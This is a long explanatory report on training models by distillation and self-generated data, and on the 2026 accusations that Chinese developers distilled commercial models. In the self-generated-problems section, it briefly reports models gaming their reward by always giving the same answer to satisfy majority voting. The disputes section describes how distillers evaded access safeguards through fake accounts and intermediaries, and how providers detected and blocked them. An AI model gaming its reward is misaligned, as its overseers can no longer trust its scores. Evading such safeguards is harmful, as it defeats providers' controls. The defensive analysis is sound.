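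Reasoning traces have weakened that objection for mathematics and code, where R1's students do solve the problems. It still applies to factual knowledge. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on science and mathematics but scored 3.0 on SimpleQA, compared with 39.4 for GPT-4o. Part of the gap is there because Phi-4's developers trained it to decline questions instead of guessing. Most of it probably reflects size, since a small model has less room for rarely used facts, and no collection of traces will contain more than a fraction of the teacher's knowledge.

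*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that student models with 3 billion parameters or fewer often learned more from short traces or weaker teachers than from long traces or stronger teachers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that a student's capabilities also depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs its developer can get and on the compute available for training.

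Safeguards don't automatically transfer to the student either. A set of mathematics and coding traces contains few examples of the teacher refusing a dangerous request, so the student has little chance to learn when to refuse. The Forum and Anthropic both give this as a reason to worry about distillation.

A student can do better than its teacher's average because the filters keep only the teacher's successes. A teacher that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts can supply a correct solution. But if it never solves the problem, more sampling produces nothing that passes the checker. DeepSeek concluded in the R1 paper that distillation is economical, but that going beyond the current limits may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

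A developer can also get this far without someone else's model. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1, which has 35 billion active parameters out of a trillion, from scratch and without distilling any third party's model. It scored 97.0 percent on AIME 2025 and 52.8 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. Microsoft had to pay for the pretraining and long reinforcement-learning runs that distillation avoids.

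## How far can a model improve on data it generates itself?

A recipient without a stronger teacher has to improve its own model, or one it has downloaded, by training it on that model's output. This can work very well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. It works much less well when only the model itself checks its output.

### Sample, check, train, repeat

Zelikman and colleagues described an early version of the method in *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner. They started with questions and answers but no worked solutions. The loop has four steps, as *EpiCaR* (2026) sets them out:

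1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. Software keeps only the attempts that reach the right answer.
3. Where the model failed, it gets the right answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads there.
4. The trainer fine-tunes the model on everything kept, and the improved model starts again.

The general name for this approach is expert iteration. The "expert" is the model when it makes many attempts and keeps only the correct ones. This works better than answering once, and training moves the model's single answers toward the expert's level. Reinforcement learning does much the same in smaller steps, and also pushes the model away from wrong attempts. In STaR, the model that generates the text stays fixed for a whole round, so the provider's chips would need new weights only once per round.

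Text that a model generates contains nothing the model couldn't already write. Training on it unfiltered can still help up to a point, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, but most new information has to come from elsewhere. Some comes from the answer key, which people wrote. Checking an attempt against the key provides one bit of information if the model solves the problem half the time, but an average of only 0.08 bits if it solves the problem once in a hundred attempts, because the result is nearly always "wrong". An environment can provide more, such as the error message from a failed program or text from a search engine that the model may never have seen. The developer also adds information by choosing the problems and which attempts to keep.

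A system can improve a great deal on data it generates itself if it has a perfect checker. *LongZero* (2026) traces the idea back to AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself. The rules of Go determine who won, so every game could be scored automatically and reliably.

The loop needs some initial successes. STaR's starting model had to do better than chance, and GPT-2, a small 2019 model, couldn't start the loop even on arithmetic. On yes-or-no questions, a guess is right half the time, so a lot of bad reasoning gets through the filter.

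### The gap between generating and checking

When there is no answer key, the model can judge its own attempts. This helps only if it is better at recognizing right answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, made this measurable by defining the generation-verification gap:

$$\text{gap} = J(f_{\text{kept}}) - J(f)$$

Here $J(f)$ is the accuracy of all the model's attempts, and $J(f_{\text{kept}})$ is the accuracy of those that it keeps after judging them.

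Suppose a model gets 60 percent of its attempts right. When it judges those attempts, it accepts 90 percent of the right ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. From 100 attempts it keeps 54 right and 12 wrong, so 82 percent of the kept attempts are right, and the gap between that and the original 60 percent is 22 points. If it accepted right and wrong attempts at the same rate, the gap would be zero, however many attempts it made.

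Song and colleagues measured the gap for models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered every problem 128 times and judged each answer once. These are the results for the Qwen2 family, with accuracy in percent and the gap in brackets:

| Task | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 26.2 (+0.2) | 48.8 (+1.3) | 76.4 (+2.4) | 81.7 (+2.5) |
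| 4×4 Sudoku | 0.7 (−0.1) | 0.6 (0.0) | 2.1 (−0.1) | 8.8 (+17.0) |
| Factual questions | 6.5 (−0.1) | 13.9 (0.0) | 29.1 (+0.8) | 41.5 (+0.3) |

Only the largest models could check Sudoku solutions, even though checking a Sudoku is easier than solving it. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' pretraining data included examples of people checking mathematics, but not Sudoku. On factual questions, the gap was close to zero at every model size. A model that doesn't know who wrote a book usually can't tell whether its guess is right either.

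The gaps in school mathematics look small partly because the larger models had few mistakes left to correct. Averaged over the problems, the gap rose from 0.4 percent of the possible improvement for the smallest model to 20 percent for the largest. With the more reliable judging methods, this share grew roughly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. A recipient that starts from a strong open model can therefore expect self-training to fix a larger share of the model's mistakes than it would for a weaker one.

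Repeating the process soon stopped helping. When Song and colleagues trained models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on their own judgments, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of size. The models also became less likely to find a right answer even once in many attempts, because on some questions they settled on wrong answers they judged to be right. Using the true answers instead of the model's judgments prevented this, at least in the test with the 7-billion-parameter model, but using a larger model as the judge did not.

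These models are old and wrote at most 512 tokens per answer, so today's reasoning models are probably much better judges. But *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found a similar dependence on size in Google's Gemma 3 models. After training on their own judgments of logic puzzles, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose only from 7.8 to 8.4 percent, while the 12-billion model came close to the 27-billion one.

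### Model collapse

Models trained on model-written text may also get steadily worse. Suppose a fact appears in one passage in a thousand. A model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 passages to train its successor. The chance that none contains the fact is $0.999^{1000}$, about 37 percent. If that happens, the successor can't learn the fact or pass it on. Over several generations, common material replaces rare material.

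Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known study of this effect, model collapse, in 2024. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites their work and that of Dohmatob and colleagues for the view that collapse also affects larger models and that even a small share of synthetic data can cause it.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse comes from discarding the real data. When they kept the original data and added each generation's synthetic data to it, the collapse no longer occurred. In the rare-fact example, the training data would still include the original passages that contain the fact.

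A recipient can easily keep its human-written text, and a good checker removes errors before they spread, so collapse is more a risk of careless training than a limit on what self-training can achieve. But avoiding collapse doesn't by itself make the model better.

### More reliable, or more capable?

Even with a perfect checker, reinforcement learning might only make a model more reliable at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$,

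$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Before reinforcement learning, a base model might solve problem A in 30 percent of its attempts and problem B in 2 percent. After training, it might solve A 90 percent of the time and B never. Its average success rate on a single attempt would have risen from 16 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

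Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. When the researchers read the base model's answers to 25 problems it rarely got right, they found sound reasoning in at least one attempt for 24 of them. Distillation from a stronger teacher, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

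Newer work supports the basic finding. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) picked out 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training. With 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. In November 2026, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) looked inside models doing arithmetic and concluded that training changes which answers come out, but not how the model internally represents its errors. (RLVR, for "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", is the usual name for training on answers that software can check.)

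For a recipient, pass@k determines how many problems the sampling step can collect solutions for. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of at least one solution. This takes a lot of inference, but that is the kind of compute the allocation provides.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) explains how training can lose solutions the base model had. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of being correct, a group of eight contains no correct attempt 92 percent of the time. GRPO learns nothing from those groups. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same weights and can make the rare solution even rarer before training ever rewards it. This may be why the true answers protected the model in Song and colleagues' experiment but not in longer reinforcement-learning runs.

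### Training that widens the range

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that the decline in pass@k can hide real progress. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with ordinary reinforcement learning and tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of these, mostly early in the run, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the total it could solve fell.

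Much of the damage came from continuing to train on problems the model could already solve. Between the fifth and twentieth passes over the training problems, average accuracy on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

Chen and colleagues' own method gives most weight to problems on which all eight attempts fail. There are no right attempts to reward in those groups, so the trainer makes the wrong ones less likely, which shifts probability toward approaches that the model hasn't tried. The results are in percent:

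| Test | Attempts allowed | Base model | GRPO | Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1 | 64.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| MATH-500 | 256 | 96.2 | 93.0 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 7.4 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 63.3 |

The ten-point gain over the base model on AIME amounts to three problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, the method roughly matched the base model at 256 attempts per problem. So the experiment is stronger evidence that training can preserve the range of problems a model can solve than that it can widen that range by much.

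Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got a larger effect by adding a little outside help. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, while their method raised it by 9.8. In each of three rounds, a teacher model wrote solutions to 20 problems at the edge of what the student could solve, and reinforcement learning then built on those solutions. A recipient in this scenario has no stronger teacher, but mathematicians could write the roughly 60 solutions instead. Cai and colleagues didn't test human-written solutions, so it is a guess that these would work too.

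Another possibility is to train for longer. In 2025, Nvidia's ProRL project reported that thousands of steps of reinforcement learning enabled a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve problems that its base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sides by arguing that training first narrows a model's range and later widens it. Chen and colleagues saw the opposite, with gains early and losses later. They trained on the same 7,500 or so mathematics problems 20 times, whereas ProRL's later version also covered code, science, instruction-following and logic puzzles. That variety may matter more than the number of steps.

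ProRL's progress stalled after about 3,000 steps. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) restarted it in *BroRL* by raising the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512. A solution with a 1 percent chance per attempt appears in about 15 percent of groups of 16 and more than 99 percent of groups of 512. The larger groups also used the chips more efficiently and nearly doubled throughput. An inference-only allocation could supply the extra attempts, but the recipient's trainer would still have to process them.

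### From reliable steps to new results

A model can gain the ability to solve problems that were out of reach in practice just by becoming more reliable at the kinds of steps it can already do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that errors compound over a long chain of reasoning. If a solution takes 100 steps and a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it completes the whole solution about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds in 37 percent of attempts.

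Developers can train for this by chaining problems, so that the answer to one becomes an input to the next. Chaining also turns existing problems into harder ones without anyone writing new answers. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on chains of two problems did better on chains of three than models trained on single problems. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 74 percent instead of 46, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78 percent instead of 58.

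Other experiments found limits to this kind of improvement. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped a model solve chains of three to five parts only if it had already seen worked examples with two parts. Without those examples it didn't improve at all, even though it could do each part separately. *OMEGA* (2025) tested problems that called for a new strategy, and accuracy after training stayed near zero in most cases.

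Self-training has nevertheless produced solutions that nobody had found before. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on one unsolved problem at a time. The model made 512 attempts per step for 50 steps. A program scored each attempt on a continuous scale, such as how fast a piece of code ran, which gives more guidance than a right-or-wrong verdict. The training favored the best attempts over a high average score, since one excellent solution was enough.

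The method set new records on almost every problem tested, without using a stronger model. It produced a routine for Nvidia's A100 chip that ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. It also lowered the best known upper bound on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős from 0.380924 to 0.380876. A typical run cost about $500.

The results came partly from search, because the system could start new attempts from its best earlier solutions. Each run also produced a model specialized for one problem rather than a generally better model, though a recipient could still add the solutions to a training set. *CURIO* (2026) applied the approach to Qwen3 models with 8 to 235 billion parameters and added a reward for unusual choices whose results were hard to predict. It beat similar training without that reward on five of six mathematical tasks.

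### Problems that the model writes itself

A recipient will eventually run short of problems with known answers. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), the model writes its own problems using short computer programs. It proposes a program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The problem can then be to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from examples. The computer supplies the right answer each time and rejects programs that are unsafe or give different results on different runs.

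R-Zero, another 2025 system, trains a challenger that poses problems together with a solver that tries to answer them. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes this approach as a curriculum the system generates for itself, but adds that such methods often do poorly on open-domain questions, which ask for facts on any subject, because they lack varied data and tools. Dr. Zero gives the model a search engine so it can find new facts from outside. Its search agents, trained without any curated questions or answers, matched or beat strong agents trained on such data.

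Systems like these are unstable without a check from outside the model. The challenger may find a type of problem that earns it reward but teaches the solver nothing, which *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites as one explanation for why long runs stop improving. Some systems treat the model's most common answer as the right one. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) cites an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which prolonged training of this kind taught models to ignore the question and always give the same answer, which earns full reward because the answers all agree. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports that collapse is the normal outcome unless developers control which problems enter the training set and tie the reward to something outside the model.

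### Samples from weaker models

The model that generates the samples can even be weaker than the one that learns from them. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024) gave a small and a large model the same amount of compute to generate solutions to reasoning problems. A model a third of the size can make three attempts with the compute the larger one uses for a single attempt. If the large model solves a problem 40 percent of the time and the small one 25 percent, three small attempts have a 58 percent chance of including a right answer.

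In the experiments, the small model's samples covered more problems in more varied ways, and models trained on them consistently did better. This improvement depends on being able to identify the correct attempts, and it doesn't extend to problems the small model never solves. A weak model is also less useful as a judge. Song and colleagues found that smaller models couldn't always improve a larger one by grading its answers.

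This is another reason why limiting the provider's chips to weaker models wouldn't keep a recipient from producing useful training data.

### Fields where checking is expensive

*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) observes that most work on self-generated problems stays within mathematics and code because those fields have ready-made checkers. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes computational, factual and aesthetic gaps between generating and checking. The computational gap, which covers puzzles, proofs and programs, is the easiest to exploit.

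For facts, Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models invented statements, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognize a fact before they could recall it, which seems to contradict Song and colleagues' near-zero gap. But these models were given a candidate answer to judge, whereas a model that trains on its own output has to come up with the right answer first. The gap between recognition and recall also usually closed once a model had seen a fact often enough. Self-training might therefore strengthen half-learned facts, but it can't supply facts that never appeared in the training data.

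A model that checks its own work would also let some outdated claims through. When the researchers changed an answer and trained the models on the new one, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct.

People often disagree about what makes a good answer in writing, strategy or advice. A model can prefer a stronger model's writing to its own without being able to match it, so training can exploit some gap between its ability to judge and its ability to write. But the recipient would have to rely on a model as the judge, and the *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* survey notes that the judge's competence then limits what training can achieve. Laboratory science may have a good test, but running it can take weeks and a room full of equipment.

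### What a recipient could gain

In mathematics and programming, a recipient could expect to clearly improve on the model it started with. Cursor did so with Composer 2, which it built from an open-weight model, and Microsoft built MAI-Thinking-1 without distilling another developer's model. Both companies had far more computing power and engineering skill than many recipients would, but their results show that a developer can build a very capable model without a stronger teacher.

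Most of the gain would probably be in reliability, which matters a lot for agents because they have to get many steps right in a row. The pass@k experiments that found a hard ceiling mostly used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and fairly short training, and the records set by gpt-oss-120b make it hard to believe that the ceiling is general. Nobody seems to have published full pass@k curves for a long training run on a frontier-sized open model, so it is still unclear how much such a run would widen the range of problems the model can solve.

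The recipient is likely to run out of good problems and ways to check answers before it runs out of samples. It would need programmers to build test environments and specialists to write hard questions with reliable answers. A country with strong universities and a software industry could do this for code, engineering and much of mathematics. For medicine or law, it would have to pay doctors and lawyers to grade cases, and progress would depend on how many it could hire.

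## What have the disputes over distilling commercial models shown?

A developer that wants a stronger teacher than any open-weight model can use a commercial service such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. Since early 2025, the American companies behind these services have accused rivals, mostly Chinese ones, of training on their outputs without permission. If the accusations are right, a determined buyer can collect millions of outputs even when the seller sees every request and wants to stop it. It is far less clear how much those outputs improved any released model, because the accusers and the accused hold nearly all the evidence.

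These disputes are the closest real parallel to an inference-only allocation, because the accused companies could buy a model's outputs but had neither its weights nor the chips it ran on. In most ways they were worse off than a recipient of such an allocation would be. The seller could read their prompts, hide the model's reasoning and close their accounts, whereas a recipient running an open-weight model on the provider's chips would face few such obstacles. The accused companies also couldn't load their own models onto the seller's chips to generate rollouts for reinforcement learning. Their one advantage was that they could train on outputs from the best commercial models, which are stronger than the best open-weight ones.

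### The accusations

OpenAI began complaining about DeepSeek in early 2025, soon after R1's release. On February 12, 2026, it sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Just Security reports that OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting outputs. Around the same time, Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini. According to The Decoder, Google blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge.

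On February 23, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running large campaigns to distill Claude. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, was also accused in a June letter. In July, US officials accused Moonshot of stealing intellectual property to build its Kimi K3 model.

The US government made its broadest accusation on September 8, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory about distillation by six companies (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*). Two days later, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report with details on seven Chinese developers. On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling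 models*).

### How many exchanges

Anthropic has published the most numbers. It counts exchanges (a request to Claude and the reply), but over periods that range from two weeks to three months, and it gives no periods for its February figures. The daily averages below are each total divided by the number of days in its period.

| Company | Exchanges | Period | Average per day | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
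| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not stated | Unknown | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not stated | Unknown | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not stated | Unknown | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May–July 2026 | 1.6 million | September 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May–July 2026 | 250,000 | September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | 860,000 | September 2026 |
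| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 200,000 | September 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 20,000 | September 2026 |

Moonshot's total in the September figures is well above DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times as high. DeepSeek's count for two weeks of July is also 80 times its February total. DeepSeek may have stepped up its collecting, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it, but there is no way to tell without knowing what period the February total covers.

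The number of exchanges is also only a rough measure of how much training data a company collected. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of three million exchanges to clean up data it already had. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed the customers Claude's replies as if they came from Kimi. It saved at least some of those replies for training. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering, such as building the infrastructure for its own model development. Anthropic doesn't report how many exchanges became training examples.

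A recipient with a few hundred chips could probably generate as much text as the largest campaign Anthropic has measured, although from a weaker teacher. If Alibaba's 151 million replies averaged 2,000 tokens, they came to about 300 billion tokens. At the speed DeepSeek reported for its own servers, about 20 H800 chips running continuously for three months could generate that much. If the replies averaged 10,000 tokens, it would take about 100 chips. Processing the prompts would require more, especially for coding agents with long histories, as would using a model larger than DeepSeek's.

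### Who attributed the traffic

The accusers attributed the distillation themselves, using records that only they hold. In February, Anthropic said it was highly confident in its attributions, citing network addresses, data attached to the requests, and in some cases matching observations by other companies. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with that company's published product plans. Outsiders could check this kind of evidence, but Anthropic hasn't released the records they would need.

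The September report contains more specific claims. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese developer, had Claude write the software for its distillation work and monitor its training runs. If so, Anthropic could read about the training in the requests themselves instead of inferring it from traffic patterns, and that evidence would be much harder to explain away. But Anthropic also found that some of the accounts carrying Alibaba's requests carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Several developers can evidently use the same intermediary, so identifying the account isn't enough to establish who made a request.

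OpenAI has published less about Moonshot. It first noticed low-level activity on July 1, 2026, and on July 24 and 25 it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. By July 28, when it stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI tied only a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on Moonshot's behalf and wasn't sure that the rest was related. OpenAI offered no technical evidence for the link and declined to share more, citing security.

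Publishing the telltale signs would help the next campaign avoid them, but keeping them secret means outsiders have to take the attribution on trust. The government advisory may not add much independent support, because Anthropic was already sharing its technical findings with the authorities in February, and three of the six companies in the advisory are the ones it named then. The agencies may also have intelligence of their own.

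Anthropic could describe the campaigns in such detail because it could read the traffic, including police and company data that the accused companies' customers had entered. A provider of an allocation would have to read the work of the recipient's hospitals and ministries to be as confident about what the recipient was doing.

### From exchanges to a better model

Proof that Alibaba sent the requests would not show that it trained on the replies or that doing so improved its models.

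Anthropic's most direct claim about training is that Alibaba turned Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning data and used it to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic doesn't explain how it knows which versions received the data. The MiniMax case gives some indirect support. Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out in the meantime, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, which suggests that it considered the newer outputs worth having.

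It is harder to establish how much the models improved. The clearest test would be to train the same model with and without the disputed data and compare the results. Only the accused company has the base model, the rest of the training data and the recipe, and it has no reason to publish such a test. Anthropic has run distillation experiments on models of its own choosing, including the comparison of full and summarized reasoning traces, and found large gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. These results make it plausible that the accused companies' models gained a lot, but they don't measure how much Qwen or Kimi gained, because those models also went through pretraining and reinforcement learning that Anthropic had no part in.

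The number of exchanges also can't replace the missing measurement. In the s1 experiment, 1,000 well-chosen traces helped a model almost as much as all 59,000 did, so OpenAI's 16,000 prompts could be plenty, and most of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges might have added little. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure are less than a fifth of the 800,000 samples it used to distill R1 into smaller models. But in some of those exchanges, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, and the value of a grade hardly depends on how much text the teacher model writes.

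Zhipu's GLM-5.3 shows how hard it can be to tell where a model's skill came from. Anthropic warned that it rivaled Claude Mythos in hacking ability, Ruberry reports. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos, which wasn't publicly available. It says that Zhipu gave another American company's top model security exercises built from public data on software flaws, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the replies. GLM-5.3 therefore can't have gained its skill by copying Mythos's outputs. Some of the skill may have come from the other company's model and some from Zhipu's own training, since a program can check whether an attempt at such an exercise has succeeded. Nobody has published figures that separate the two.

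### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the US agencies on September 9. According to eSecurity Planet, the ministry said that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique.

The accusers accept distillation as a technique. Anthropic calls it legitimate and notes that leading labs routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to distilling someone else's model in secret, against the terms of service and through false accounts. It alleges about 24,000 such accounts in the February cases alone, and says that people set up accounts of this kind with stolen card details and credentials. These acts would be offenses whatever the buyer did with the text, so the legitimacy of distillation doesn't excuse them.

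The accused companies have said less in public. In documents published alongside its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model had trained on web pages, which contain text by other companies' models. This makes distillation hard to prove from the outside, because a model may sound like ChatGPT, or even call itself ChatGPT, after training on the many ChatGPT answers people have posted online. DeepSeek's denial concerns R1, so it doesn't address the 2026 accusations. Johnson asked Moonshot about OpenAI's charge but reported no answer.

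Independent researchers questioned the July claims about Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, found several who saw no evidence of distillation, and some who pointed to technical innovations in the model. They had a strong case at the time, but seven weeks later Anthropic published its count of 23 million Moonshot exchanges. The innovations don't rule out distillation, because a company can design a better model and also train it on someone else's outputs.

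Others think distillation is acceptable. Qué!'s *OpenAI acusa a Kimi de destilación* (2026) reports that Nvidia called it "competition". Nvidia gains from having more AI developers because it sells them chips. The Decoder was amused that Google and OpenAI were complaining about data theft. Both companies trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, much of it without permission.

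### What the accusers stand to gain

OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse. Kimi is one of several Chinese open-weight models that, as Johnson notes, give customers good enough performance for little or no money. Evidence that such a model depends on stolen work could put customers off and encourage governments to restrict it.

The accusers also want changes in policy. Anthropic used its February disclosure to argue for export controls on chips. One of its arguments was that people wrongly take fast Chinese progress as proof that the controls don't work, when much of that progress comes from American models. This is reasonable, but it depends on how much the Chinese models gained from distillation, which the public evidence doesn't show.

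Anthropic's second point is that restricting chips also limits distillation, because distilling on a large scale takes advanced chips. This point is weaker, because the chips that generate the answers belong to the seller or its cloud provider. The buyer needs its own chips only to train the student, which took little more than a day on 64 H100s in the worked example based on R1. Chip limits would constrain pretraining the student, or a long run of reinforcement learning after the distillation, much more. Even the limit on reinforcement learning could be partly eased if the recipient of an inference-only allocation generated its rollouts on the provider's chips.

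None of this disproves the accusations, and Anthropic also had a commercial reason to keep quiet, because distillers pay for what they use. According to 许, Anthropic admits it turned away a meaningful amount of revenue on trillions of tokens. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, each trillion would bring in $5 million.

### Did the defenses work?

On October 12, Anthropic announced early evidence that new defenses had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens". These are the tokens of Claude's hidden reasoning, so the figure doesn't cover ordinary answers.

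The defenses restrict access to the reasoning, block requests that seem designed to extract it, and make repeated attempts more expensive. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began. That is much faster than in the summer, when the company was recording millions of exchanges per day.

But Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. Suppose distillers were taking 120 units of reasoning a day, of which Anthropic could see 100. If its defenses cut the visible part to 1 and don't affect the rest, it measures a drop of 99 percent, while the true drop is 82.5 percent. Anthropic also made the claim when some of the measures were only weeks old, and it had written in September that distillers responded to its earlier defenses by developing new techniques.

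Even a 99 percent cut can leave enough data to be useful. One percent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of samples DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. Distillers can still learn from the summaries and final answers, though less well than from full traces.

Some distillers will respond to safeguards on one model by switching to another. Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, because the model's safeguards made the results worse. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and to another company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. Anthropic acknowledges this limit, and 许 reports that it wants other developers and hosting companies to adopt similar defenses. Such defenses still wouldn't cover open-weight models.

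Ordinary customers pay part of the price:

- Some developers have to rewrite software that edits earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* acknowledges that such editing has legitimate uses and offers substitutes for them. The restriction applied at first only to new accounts, but on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it covers every account that uses the programming interface.
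- The software that blocks extraction sometimes blocks innocent requests. Anthropic puts the rate below 0.1 percent, and since September 24 it has charged for blocked requests, mistakes included.
- Customers whose accounts look suspicious may have to prove their identity or lose access.

A false-positive rate of 0.1 percent is low, but it matters more as the defenses deter distillers. A service might receive 100 million ordinary requests a day and 3 million from distillers, about as many as Alibaba sent at its peak. If the software blocks 90 percent of the distillers' requests and 0.1 percent of the ordinary ones, it makes 2.7 million correct blocks and 100,000 mistaken ones. If the distillers then cut their requests by 99 percent, the correct blocks fall to 27,000 while the mistaken ones stay at 100,000, so most of the blocked requests come from honest customers.

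The US agencies' advice carries a similar risk. According to eSecurity Planet, the agencies recommend that companies share information, watch for distillation and change a model's responses when they suspect it. A customer may not notice that an answer has been made less useful on purpose, whereas they would know if their request had been blocked.

### What contract and copyright law offer

The accusers' most straightforward claim is breach of contract. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, and both say the campaigns broke their terms of service. A seller can close an account for a breach without going to court.

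Suing for money is much harder. The seller has to show who agreed to the terms, which is difficult when the name on the account is false. A developer that bought its transcripts from a reseller may never have agreed to them. Damages normally cover the loss that the breach caused, so the seller would have to prove that its outputs improved the rival's model and that it lost sales as a result. This runs into the same gap in the evidence as before. A seller that won would still have to collect from a company with most of its assets in China.

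In the United States, federal copyright law can block a contract claim because it overrides state-law claims that amount to a private version of copyright. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed, largely on this ground, a suit by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that had copied its public posts. An AI company would argue that its case is different because it is enforcing a promise made by its own customer. Courts disagree about when that argument succeeds.

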